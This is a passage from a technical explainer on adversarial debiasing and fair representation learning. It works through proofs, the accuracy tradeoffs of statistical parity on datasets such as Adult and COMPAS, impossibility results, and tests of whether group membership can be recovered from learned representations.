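| Average score, r = 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Positive decisions, r = 0 | 50% | 76% |
| Positive decisions, r = 1 | 92% | 76% |

The new score equals 0.6(u − r) + 0.6. Since u averages 1 in group 1 and 0 in the other group, with the same spread, the negative weight on r cancels the group information in u, and u − r has the same distribution in both groups. Deleting r from the data would still leave u averaging one point higher in group 1.

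The model therefore needs access to r to become independent of it, and people with the same measurement no longer get the same score. At u = 1, the original rule gives probabilities of 0.67 in group 0 and 0.80 in group 1, while the debiased rule gives 0.77 and 0.65. The debiased rule ranks people by their position within their own group, much like the feature repair of Feldman and colleagues. Whether this is fair depends on why the groups differ, which an adversary cannot determine.

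Adversarial debiasing can also correct a model that cannot be retrained. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses it to train a separate adjuster applied after the original model.

### What a defeated adversary proves

If the best possible adversary can predict S no better with Ŷ than without it, then Ŷ is independent of S and statistical parity holds. The proof takes three steps.

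Among people who receive a particular output ŷ, let p be the share who belong to group 1. If the adversary predicts that each of them belongs to group 1 with probability q, its average log loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This is smallest when q = p, so the best possible adversary predicts the true share for each output. Its loss for that output is then −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the entropy of p.

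Averaging over all outputs gives the conditional entropy H(S | Ŷ), the uncertainty about S that remains once Ŷ is known. An adversary that does not use Ŷ can at best predict the overall share of group 1, which gives a loss of H(S), the entropy of S. For two groups of equal size, H(S) is ln 2, or about 0.693.

The overall share of group 1 is the average of the shares p. The entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, so the average of the entropies is lower than the entropy of the average unless every p is the same. If the best adversary's loss equals H(S), the share of group 1 must therefore be the same at every output. Ŷ is then independent of S, and so is any yes-or-no decision based on Ŷ. The same argument applies to Z, and if Z is independent of S, so is the output of every model built on Z.

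The theorem requires the loss to reach H(S) exactly, and a loss slightly below that can still leave a substantial parity gap. The lender in the earlier example approved 45 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B, with 100 applicants in each. Group A therefore makes up 58 per cent of approved applicants and 45 per cent of rejected ones, so an adversary that sees only the decision can reach a loss of 0.684, compared with a maximum of 0.693. The parity gap of 13 percentage points lowers the loss by just over 1 per cent, which an engineer could easily mistake for training noise.

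A separate proposition concerns whether training gets to that point. Let W₀ be predictor weights that give everyone the same output, and U₀ be adversary weights that ignore the output. If the adversary has converged to weights U\*, switching to U₀ can't lower its loss. If the predictor has converged to W\*, switching to W₀ can't raise the adversary's loss. And against a constant output no adversary can do better than U₀. Together these give:

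L_A(W\*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W\*, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W\*, U₀)

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and the output doesn't help the adversary. But the first two inequalities assume that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, so that neither can get stuck at a merely local optimum. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks don't satisfy this assumption.

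The other assumptions also fail in practice. Training may not converge. The adversary is a single, partly trained network of limited size, not the best possible adversary. If it can compute only linear functions, its failure to predict group membership rules out only linear relationships between the representation and the group. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that an encoder trained against a weak adversary may leave bias that a stronger one can uncover. The proof also concerns the whole population, while an adversary's loss on the training sample only estimates its loss on new people. The theorem therefore describes the target, and whether a particular encoder has reached it has to be measured.

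### How the adversary's inputs and data select the criterion

An adversary that receives only Ŷ enforces parity. To enforce equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues also give it the true label Y. If the base rates differ, Y carries information about S that the adversary can use whatever the predictor does. The adversary's loss therefore cannot rise above H(S | Y), and the predictor can raise it toward that limit only by removing the information about S that Ŷ adds to Y. At the optimum Ŷ adds none, and equalized odds holds. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with a positive label.

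On Adult, with sex as S, this brought the two groups' error rates close together:

| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to be high earners | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to be low earners | 44.9% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% |

Neither remaining difference is statistically significant. The second row shows that the gap closed mainly because the model missed more of the high-earning men than before, while it found hardly any more of the high-earning women. Equalized odds measures only the difference in error rates between groups, regardless of which group's rate changed.

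Beutel and colleagues choose between the same criteria by selecting the adversary's training data, and their adversary takes Z as input. Their example is a classifier that detects dangerous content and should not depend on the content's topic. Training the adversary on all content pushes the encoder to remove the topic altogether. If the adversary trains only on harmless content, the encoder can keep topic-specific signs of danger, such as particular slurs, as long as harmless content looks alike in Z across topics.

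In their experiments on the Adult dataset, the adversary's sample contained only high earners, only low earners, or equal numbers of both. As the theory predicts, the sample of high earners most improved equal opportunity among high earners, and the sample of low earners most improved the equivalent measure among low earners. The mixed sample improved every measure.

A mixed sample doesn't automatically enforce parity. If it contains equal numbers of high- and low-earning men and women, income is unrelated to sex within the sample. The adversary then couldn't predict sex better than chance from the output of even a perfect income classifier, but that classifier would still violate parity in the population, where more men than women earn over $50,000. To enforce parity, the sample has to keep each group's actual mix of labels.

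Only the adversary needs S, and it needs few examples. A sample of 500 people, about 1.5 per cent of the training data, had a clear effect in most cases. This is useful where S is private or expensive to collect, since the finished encoder can work without it.

LAFTR, the method in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, changes the adversary's loss to make the link to each fairness criterion exact. For parity, the adversary's score is the sum of the shares of group 0 and group 1 that it identifies correctly, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1.

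No classifier that uses Z can have a parity gap larger than the best adversary's score, because an adversary can copy any such classifier's decisions. If it copies the lender's decisions, it guesses "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone rejected. It guesses correctly for 45 per cent of group A and 68 per cent of group B, so it scores 0.45 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.13, which equals the parity gap. If the classifier favours group B, the adversary makes the opposite guesses. The best adversary scores at least as high as this copy, so its score is at least as large as the gap.

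For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y, and its score is the sum of the same quantity computed separately for actual positives and actual negatives. Among people who would repay, the lender approves both groups at the same rate, which adds 0 to the score. Among people who would default, the approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.10. The total again equals the classifier's violation, which is the sum of the two gaps. For equal opportunity, the score includes the term for only one label.

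This score has two advantages over log loss. It is in the same units as the parity gap, so a gap of 13 points appears as 0.13, whereas log loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.684. It also gives both groups equal weight. If 90 per cent of people belong to group A, an adversary that always guesses "A" is right 90 per cent of the time but scores 0. However, the score can be hard to optimise by gradients once smoothed for training. On Adult, each version of the score tended to give the best accuracy for its own criterion when the permitted gap was small. The paper attributes uneven results elsewhere to unstable training.

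The bound also explains why LAFTR's adversary takes Z as input. The copying adversary needs only the classifier's output, so using an adversary limited to that output does little more than add the classifier's own gap to the classifier's loss, and it does not limit the gap of other classifiers. An adversary that takes Z as input is stronger, and the bound then also applies to classifiers that others train on Z later.

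An experiment tested this on the records of more than 60,000 patients, with S indicating whether a patient was over 70. The researchers trained each encoder on one task, froze it, and then trained ordinary networks on its output to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. LAFTR had the smallest violation of equalized odds on seven of the ten. Training against an adversary that saw only the classifier's output and the label worked about as well as adding a simple fairness penalty to the original classifier. For one kind of claim, the violation was 0.450 with that adversary and 0.199 with LAFTR.

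The bounds and proofs both rely on a strong enough adversary. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* states that its guarantee requires an adversary that can compute at least every function the predictor can. A linear adversary paired with a deep predictor does not meet this requirement.

### Why training is unstable, and what helps

The example with w and a shows how adversarial training can fail to converge. The encoder hides the groups completely only at w = 0, and the updates stop only if a is also 0. With λ = 1 and very small steps, the updates keep w² + a² constant, so the pair circles (0, 0) without reaching it. Starting from w = a = 1, w falls to 0 by the time a has risen to about 1.41. The adversary is then at its most sensitive, and the next update pushes w below 0. If the steps are simultaneous and not very small, the circle slowly widens.

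Once w is negative, Z identifies everyone's group again, with the signs swapped. The adversary still uses the old signs, so it does worse than guessing. At w = −0.5, it gives people's true group a probability of only 0.34. If training stopped there, the adversary would appear to have failed completely, yet a new one could identify every person's group.

The encoder and adversary also have to stay roughly matched. Edwards and Storkey observe that the encoder receives weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. With w = 1 and a = 10, the adversary predicts everyone's group with near certainty, and the gradient for w shrinks from 0.269 to 0.0005. With a = 0, the gradient is zero. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary whenever its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent and pausing the encoder whenever the adversary's accuracy fell below 60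 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues found their method "hard to get right and often touchy". At first, models meant to satisfy equalized odds often ended up closer to parity. It helped to increase the adversary's weight α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps taken, and to shrink the predictor's step size in proportion to 1 over that number. The adversary's influence on the predictor then grows relative to that of the main task, but the product of α and the step size still tends to zero, so the updates shrink.

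Balancing the adversary's data is a simpler remedy. When Beutel and colleagues gave the adversary equal numbers of men and women, instead of the 67 per cent men in Adult, results varied much less between repeated runs. The effect on fairness was also much stronger, but accuracy fell more. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* damps the interaction between the encoder and the adversary and lets the encoder grow more complex during training. It reports that this method hides group membership and reconstructs the data better than the earlier adversarial approach.

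*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (Feng, Yang et al., 2019) replaces the classifying adversary with a critic. The critic gives each Z a number and is trained to maximise the difference between the two groups' averages. A limit on the critic's slope keeps that difference finite. With the best critic, the difference is proportional to the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance one group's points must move to match the other group's distribution. The critic's gradient stays useful even when the groups are far apart, where a classifier's gradient shrinks.

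However, a small Wasserstein distance limits the parity gap only for models whose output changes gradually with Z. If one group is at z = 0 and the other at z = 0.01, the distance is only 0.01, but a cut-off at 0.005 separates them perfectly. Feng and colleagues also used a linear critic, which, like linear erasure, deals only with differences between the groups' averages.

Even with these remedies, adversarial training is harder to control than the alternatives. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on fairness methods that act during training, using gradient reversal for the adversarial ones because it was more stable. For most methods, changing the fairness weight predictably shifted the balance between fairness and performance, but adversarial debiasing appeared to be an exception. HSIC, which measures dependence with a fixed formula, achieved the best tradeoffs.

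*FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) combines the two approaches in a network that recommends one of several treatments, such as a drug or a marketing email, to each person. An adversary takes the network's last hidden layer as input. A second penalty shrinks the covariance between the network's final output and S, which for two groups brings their average outputs closer together. In the circling example, such a penalty would pull w towards 0 at every step, and with small enough steps the circle would become an inward spiral.

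Disparity ranges from 0, where both groups receive every treatment at the same rates, to 1, where they have no treatments in common. One test used 64,000 customers of an email campaign with three options, with S recording whether a customer had bought women's merchandise in the past year. A conventional method had a disparity of 0.498, and deleting S lowered it only to 0.478. FairITR lowered it to 0.048, although another method that trains the representation and the treatment rule separately lowered it to 0.031. FairITR had the lowest disparity of all the methods on two medical datasets, and removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty made the results less fair.

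On the email data, raising the weight on the covariance penalty steadily lowered the disparity but somewhat worsened the treatments' outcomes. Raising the weight on the adversary penalty helped only up to 0.05. Beyond that, the treatment rule generally became less fair, possibly because training became less stable.

Chen and colleagues also prove that at the game's global optimum the hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, which makes every treatment rule built on it fair. But the proof applies to a stronger adversary than the linear one in their experiments. A linear adversary can't tell the groups apart once the hidden layer has the same average in both, and equal averages don't ensure equal treatment rates. The evidence that FairITR works is therefore the disparities they measured.

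## How much accuracy does a classifier lose?

The loss depends on the fairness criterion, the base rates and the model's original accuracy. Of the three criteria, only statistical parity rules out a perfect classifier when the base rates differ, as in the lending example. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, showed that if a classifier satisfies parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

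### Why parity forces errors

Suppose a group has base rate b and the classifier approves a share p of it. A perfect classifier would approve a share b. Each wrong approval raises the number approved by one and each wrong rejection lowers it by one, so the group's error rate e is at least |b − p|. If 50 people out of 100 would repay and a lender approves 40, the lender has made at least ten mistakes.

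Under parity, p is the same in both groups, so

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |b₀ − p| + |p − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

The last step uses the triangle inequality, by which the distance from b₀ to b₁ through p cannot be shorter than the direct distance. In the earlier lending example, the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, and at least one group must have an error rate of 15 per cent or more.

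If the classifier comes close to parity but doesn't reach it, the minimum falls by the size of the remaining gap. A lender with a parity gap of 10 points has error rates that add up to at least 20 points. A similar result holds for representations, with the best possible score of LAFTR's adversary in place of the parity gap. In the lending example, if that score is 0.05, every classifier built on Z has error rates that add up to at least 25 points.

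The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. If group B were 1 per cent of the applicants, the lender could make all 30 points of error in that group, misclassifying 30 per cent of its members, and still be 99.7 per cent accurate overall.

### The bound on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon report that 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women in Adult have a high income, so under parity the error rates for the two groups add up to at least 19.7 points. Men are 67.3 per cent of the records, so the most accurate way to satisfy parity is to classify every man correctly and predict a high income for 31.0 per cent of women. The overall error is then 0.327 × 19.7, or 6.4 per cent, so no classifier that satisfies parity on Adult can be more than 93.6 per cent accurate.

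Beutel and colleagues give a base rate of 16.5 per cent for women, which would lower the minimum to 14.1 points. But other figures in the same paper imply a base rate of about 11 per cent for women: 67 per cent of the people are men, 30.6 per cent of men are high earners, and 15 per cent of high earners are women. Similarly, in the test data that Zhang and colleagues used, 590 of the 5,421 women, or 10.9 per cent, are high earners.

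Ordinary classifiers on Adult are far less accurate than 93.6 per cent. Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers, first alone and then against an adversary that took the last hidden layer as input. The table gives error rates in per cent and differences in percentage points:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference between the groups' error rates | Parity gap |
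|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

Even without an adversary, the error rates added up to 27.5 points, well above the minimum of 19.7, so the bound did not require this network to lose any accuracy. A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. Increasing the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points but added 3.5 points of error. Predicting a low income for everyone would satisfy parity exactly, with an error of 24.6 per cent.

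The bound matters more for accurate models. For a model with 5 per cent errors in each group of Adult, reaching parity would add at least 9.7 points of error, summed over the two groups. A less accurate model may also lose accuracy, because its existing errors may not help with parity. The lender in the earlier example has error rates of 15 and 20 per cent, which add up to 35 points, more than the minimum of 30. Approving 13 more people in group B to reach parity would still produce a net increase of at least five mistakes, since at least nine of them would default and at most four would repay.

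Zhao and Gordon also prove that any classifier has similar error rates in both groups if the groups have the same distribution of features or representations, the labels contain little noise, and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both. On Adult, hiding group membership did little to equalise the error rates, which differed by 10.6 to 11.6 points at every weight. The researchers attribute this gap to noisy labels and to different best rules for men and women.

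### What other experiments measured

Beutel and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer and averaged results over ten training runs. Without an adversary, its accuracy on Adult was 82.33 per cent and its parity gap was 19.1 points. The rate at which it correctly identified high earners differed by 5.9 points between men and women, and the rate for low earners differed by 10.8 points. Adding an adversary generally reduced these gaps and lowered accuracy, and balancing the adversary's data by sex strengthened both effects.

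The adversary normally trained on 2,000 people, but training it on 500 reduced unfairness even when all of them were low earners. Beutel and colleagues suggest that tuning λ more finely finds better tradeoffs between accuracy and fairness.

Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds, and accuracy on Adult fell from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. Their published counts also give the total error rate for each sex:

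| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Predicted to be high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The fairer model made 249 more mistakes than the original, and 191 of them concerned women, who were a third of the test sample. The increase among women came from low earners whom the model predicted to be high earners. Such a mistake would help a loan applicant but could harm someone facing a tax audit. The parity gap also fell, from 17.2 to 10.0 points, although the adversarial training did not target parity.

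Adding an adversary reduced performance even less on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, trained a network to predict reoffending, with race as S and an adversary that took the network's output as input. The gap between the shares of black and white defendants rated high risk fell from 21 points to 2, while the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.70 and accuracy stayed at 70 per cent. The gap in false positive rates fell from 15 points to 1, and the gap in false negative rates from 27 points to 2.

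The paper compares this with earlier methods that reached similar gaps at 65 or 66 per cent accuracy. The comparison favours the adversary, because one of those methods started from a model that was only 67 per cent accurate, so part of its lower accuracy comes from the starting model rather than from making it fairer.

The labels may also be biased. Wadsworth and colleagues point out that American authorities jail black people more often than white people for the same crimes, so records of reoffending may partly reflect how the authorities treated each group. Accuracy measures agreement with those records, as does Zhao and Gordon's bound, so some of the measured error may be disagreement with a biased label.

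### Transfer to new tasks

A data owner who releases a representation may not know what labels its users will predict. In the patient experiment described earlier, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* tested LAFTR on ten kinds of insurance claim not used to train the encoder. The researchers trained the encoder to reconstruct the patients' data, because otherwise adversarial training would remove everything irrelevant to the original label. They gave the original classification task a weight of zero, which worked better in practice.

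Averaged over the ten tasks, networks trained on the raw data violated equalized odds by 0.261, and networks trained on LAFTR's output by 0.158. The paper's text gives a smaller average improvement, of about 20 per cent. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other transferred representations. A network trained with a fairness penalty on the original task did not produce a fair representation for the new tasks, where its violations were on average similar to those of a network trained with no fairness measure.

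A later paper, *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024), reported less encouraging results after training several methods using one label and testing their representations on others. The representations worked on tasks closely correlated with the training label, but performed significantly worse on weakly correlated tasks. On a version of the Health data, some of the resulting classifiers had larger parity gaps than an ordinary model with no fairness measure. If Z had the same distribution in both groups, no classifier using it could have a parity gap, whatever the label, so these representations must still have contained information about S.

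### Why no representation is fair on every task

An encoder that hides S perfectly in its training population can still fail in another. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee parity in every population.

Any classifier that approves some people and rejects others must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If half of a population resembled the first person and the other half resembled the second, the classifier would approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The parity gap would be 100 points, even though the classifier and the encoder were the same as before.

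Smaller changes in the applicant pool can also break parity. Suppose an encoder gives each person a code of 1 or 2, and half of each group has code 1. Any classifier that uses only the codes then satisfies parity. But if 80 per cent of group A's applicants at one bank branch have code 1, compared with 50 per cent of group B's, a classifier that approves applicants with code 1 has a parity gap of 30 percentage points at that branch. Lechner and colleagues note that applicant pools differ between lenders, branches, loan sizes and dates.

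For equalized odds, the difficulty remains even if the population never changes. Lechner and colleagues consider two prediction tasks, at least one of which has different base rates in the two groups. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also guarantee that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds on both.

The lending example shows why. Suppose a representation lets classifiers predict perfectly who will repay and who will buy insurance. If every classifier that uses it must satisfy equalized odds on the repayment task, the insurance classifier must too. The share of repayers who buy insurance, r, must therefore be the same in both groups, as must the share of defaulters who buy it, q.

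The repayment classifier must also satisfy equalized odds on the insurance task, so the share of insurance buyers who repay has to be the same in both groups:

50r / (50r + 50q) = 20r / (20r + 80q)

This holds only if r or q is 0. The same condition for people who do not buy insurance holds only if r or q is 1. If both conditions hold, either all repayers and no defaulters buy insurance, or the other way round, so the insurance task is the same as the repayment task or its reverse.

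The theorem assumes the user might choose any classifier, including one meant for a different task. A user who applies each perfect classifier to its own task satisfies equalized odds on both tasks. The theorem therefore limits what an encoder can guarantee against malicious users, but does not settle what honest users can achieve.

Lechner and colleagues show that when users seek only accuracy, using a mask to delete a feature can increase or decrease equalized odds violations, depending on which other features remain. Designers therefore cannot judge a feature's effect on fairness in isolation.

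### Guarantees for a known population

These theorems are consistent with the earlier successes because, as Lechner and colleagues explain, the designers of those encoders had data from the population in which they later measured fairness. A designer can achieve parity in such a population and, for equalized odds, can use the labels of a known task. A data owner can therefore offer a narrower guarantee, limited to a stated population and criterion.

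*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that gives a high-confidence guarantee for parity. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. FRG sets aside a tenth of the training data, trains an encoder on the rest, and then trains a separate adversary to predict S from the encoder's output.

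FRG uses the adversary's predictions for the people set aside to estimate the largest parity gap any user could produce. It calculates an upper confidence limit for that gap and releases the encoder only if the limit is at most ε. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test another encoder on the same people, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would pass by luck.

The researchers tested FRG on Adult, Health and a Californian income dataset, with δ = 0.1 and 20 training runs at each setting. FRG kept the gap within the chosen limit ε in at least 90 per cent of runs, and it released an encoder in at least 90 per cent. Several other methods, including LAFTR, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, especially when ε was small. FRG's AUC matched or exceeded theirs.

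The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which FRG can only approximate by training one. It also assumes that new people come from the same population as the sample. Changing the prediction task does not affect the guarantee, because parity doesn't depend on Y, but changing the distribution of features might. FRG thus avoids the impossibility results by fixing the population in advance.

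### Adversaries compared with simpler methods

The two main alternatives to an adversary for a single classifier are regularization and post-processing. A regularizer adds a fixed penalty for unfairness to the training loss. Post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Because it begins only after training has finished, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out, it suits organisations that cannot retrain their model.

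In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary network had an accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a parity gap of 16.5 points on Adult. A simple penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions reduced the gap to 1.3 points and accuracy to 82.4 per cent.

Zhao and Gordon's adversary cut the gap on Adult to 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the two experiments started from models of different accuracy, so they do not show which approach is better. Han and colleagues tested both kinds of method side by side and found adversarial debiasing unusually hard to control.

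The simple penalty on average predictions also raised the equal opportunity gap from 8.4 to about 20 points. With Liu and colleagues' regularizer, which compares the groups' whole distributions of predictions, the parity gap was 2.4 points, the equal opportunity gap was 2.3 points, and accuracy was 83.3 per cent.

Post-processing can match adversarial debiasing almost exactly. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* compared the two on three datasets, using the adjuster described earlier, and measured these accuracies:

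| Dataset | Original model | Adversarial debiasing | Adjuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70.55% | 69.80% | 69.77% |
| Adult | 80.36% | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| COMPAS | 66.29% | 65.88% | 65.84% |

Both methods brought the ratio between the groups' rates of positive decisions close to 1. Accuracy fell most on Adult, where the original model's ratio was 0 because one group received almost no positive decisions.

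The broadest evidence for post-processing comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which evaluated more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks. In every case, post-processing the most accurate model could achieve any of the best available tradeoffs between accuracy and equal error rates. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also supports post-processing, this time for parity. On Adult, choosing decision rules for a trained logistic regression gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than a method that optimised both during training, though that method did not use an adversary.

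Combining fairness training with post-processing seldom helps. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models to a set level of fairness and then post-processed them. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used separately.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared fairness methods on image models and on models that handle both images and text. A well-tuned ordinary model matched or beat the specialised methods in many comparisons, and no method was best on every dataset. Randomly varying the training images, a technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets.

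Average accuracy can also hide losses for a particular group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) studied eight fairness methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for another. The model of Zhang and colleagues is an example, since it closed the gap in error rates between high-earning men and women mainly by misclassifying more of the men.

Current benchmarks give an organisation that makes its own decisions little reason to prefer adversarial training. Post-processing takes less computation and is at least as accurate, provided the organisation knows each person's group and may lawfully use it when deciding. If it may use S only during training, a regularizer is the simpler choice. Neither method is enough for a data owner who releases Z, because outside users train their own models and set their own thresholds. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in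 Multi-Class Classification* notes that post-processing does not remove any bias in the representation, so the owner still has to remove S from Z.

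## Can group membership still be recovered from the representation?

Group membership can often be recovered, at least in part. During training, the adversary learns from an encoder that keeps changing. Someone who receives the finished representation has an easier task, because Z is fixed and they can train a larger model for longer. In the earlier example with w = −0.5, the training adversary did worse than guessing, but a new one could identify everyone's group. Chouldechova and Roth warned in 2018 that users with more powerful models than the encoder's designers had might recover the protected attribute, which makes it hard for auditors and regulators to certify a representation as fair.

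Researchers test this by freezing the encoder and training a new model, called an attacker, to predict S from Z. If the attacker beats chance on people who were not in its training data, Z still contains information about S.

### Attacks on text encoders

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on Twitter messages. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and returns a vector. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age group. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and wording, so the text predicts them unusually well.

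The researchers trained each encoder with gradient reversal on at least 160,000 tweets. They then trained an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, using the same tweets. Every sample had equal numbers from both groups, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table gives accuracy at predicting the attribute:

| Task and hidden attribute | Model trained directly on the text | Attacker, encoder trained without an adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with an adversary |
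|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but less than a fifth of it for gender. The remaining leakage did not show in the training adversary's own accuracy, which was around 50 per cent in every case.

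On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker in the first row did even better, at 59.7 per cent, so a test on familiar data can understate the leak. Rare words may explain part of the leak, since tweets that repeated attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that some rare words strongly indicate one group but appear too seldom for training to neutralise them.

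Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Training against five at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in the first row from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task. When the researchers made sentiment correlate with race, the attacker reached 60.6 per cent with one adversary and 58.6 per cent with five. Making the single adversary larger raised the attacker's accuracy to as much as 69.4 per cent.

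*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that newly trained classifiers could still recover attributes after adversarial training, although usually less well as the adversary's weight increased. It cites the adversaries' limited capacity and the attributes' correlation with the prediction target as causes.

### Automated attacks on tabular encoders

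An attacker with the same architecture as the adversary is a fairly mild test. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) instead used automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of model and keeps the best. They tested eight methods on six datasets, including Adult, German and COMPAS, with 15 random splits of each dataset and fairness weights from 0 to 1. They trained the software to predict S from the representations of the training sample, then measured how well it predicted S for other people.

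The results depended on whether the encoder added random noise or rounded its output. Against the four methods that did so, including the variational fair autoencoder, the attacker performed close to chance at high fairness weights. It stayed well above chance at many or all weights against the other four: gradient reversal, LFR, a network trained with the MMD penalty, and a method based on invertible networks. The LFR software returned each person's full list of prototype memberships instead of a randomly drawn prototype, so it lost the protection that random drawing could give.

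A theorem in the same paper offers an explanation. If every layer of an encoder is one-to-one, mapping different inputs to different outputs, then I(Z; S) = I(X; S), because someone could in principle reverse each layer to recover X and everything it reveals about S. In the example with w, shrinking w to a millionth brings the two groups very close together, but the sign of Z still identifies each person's group.

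The theorem relies on a strong assumption, which fails at w = 0 because everyone gets the same Z. It also fails for encoders that round their output and for networks that use ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem does not cover encoders that add noise. Information about S may also remain in Z but be too hard for any practical attacker to extract. However, a ReLU version of the gradient reversal encoder also did not consistently remove S, so one-to-one layers are not the only cause of leaks.

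Noise protects people less if users can obtain several noisy copies of the same person's representation, because averaging the copies reduces the noise and makes the sensitive information easier to recover. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to part of an image model's representation, notes this risk and tests attackers that average 5 or 50 copies.

Decisions based on Z can be fair even when Z still contains information about S. On COMPAS, gradient reversal led to fair decisions at high weights, although race was still recoverable from Z. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when S and Y are correlated, a weak classifier also tends to be relatively fair. Training a better classifier on the same Z may then bring the disparity back.

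### How to read an attacker's accuracy

About 67 per cent of the people in Adult are men, so an accuracy of 0.67 at predicting sex is no better than guessing "man" every time. This baseline matters for a comparison in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025). Their encoder splits each representation into a part for the task and a residual part that absorbs the private attribute, and they discard the residual part after training. The encoder also learns to make an adversary's predictions from the task part as evenly spread over the groups as possible. Their new penalty, focal entropy, focuses on making the adversary confuse similar groups, such as people who look alike.

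On Adult, the paper reports an adversary accuracy of 0.62 for its method and 0.65 to 0.68 for seven others, including LFR and the variational fair autoencoder. It takes the other figures from earlier papers and treats lower values as better. But none of the eight accuracies is more than about a percentage point above what always guessing the majority group would give, so the ranking does not show which method leaks least about group membership. Focal entropy cannot explain the lower figure either. Adult has only two groups and the chosen setting treats both as similar, so the penalty reduces to the ordinary entropy that an earlier method in the table already used.

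An attacker that aims for accuracy can always fall back on guessing "man". A figure of 0.62 therefore suggests that the attacker trained poorly, that its data had a different mix of men and women, or that its training aimed at something other than accuracy. The number alone reveals little about the leak, as these invented attackers show:

| Attacker's behaviour | Men identified | Women identified | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
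|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "man" for everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Guesses "man" for a random 85% of people | 85% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Does equally well on both groups | 62% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Finds every woman | 43% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of each group that the attacker identifies correctly, so its chance level is 0.5 whatever the group sizes. The last three attackers have the same accuracy, even though the fourth has learned a great deal about sex and the second has learned nothing.

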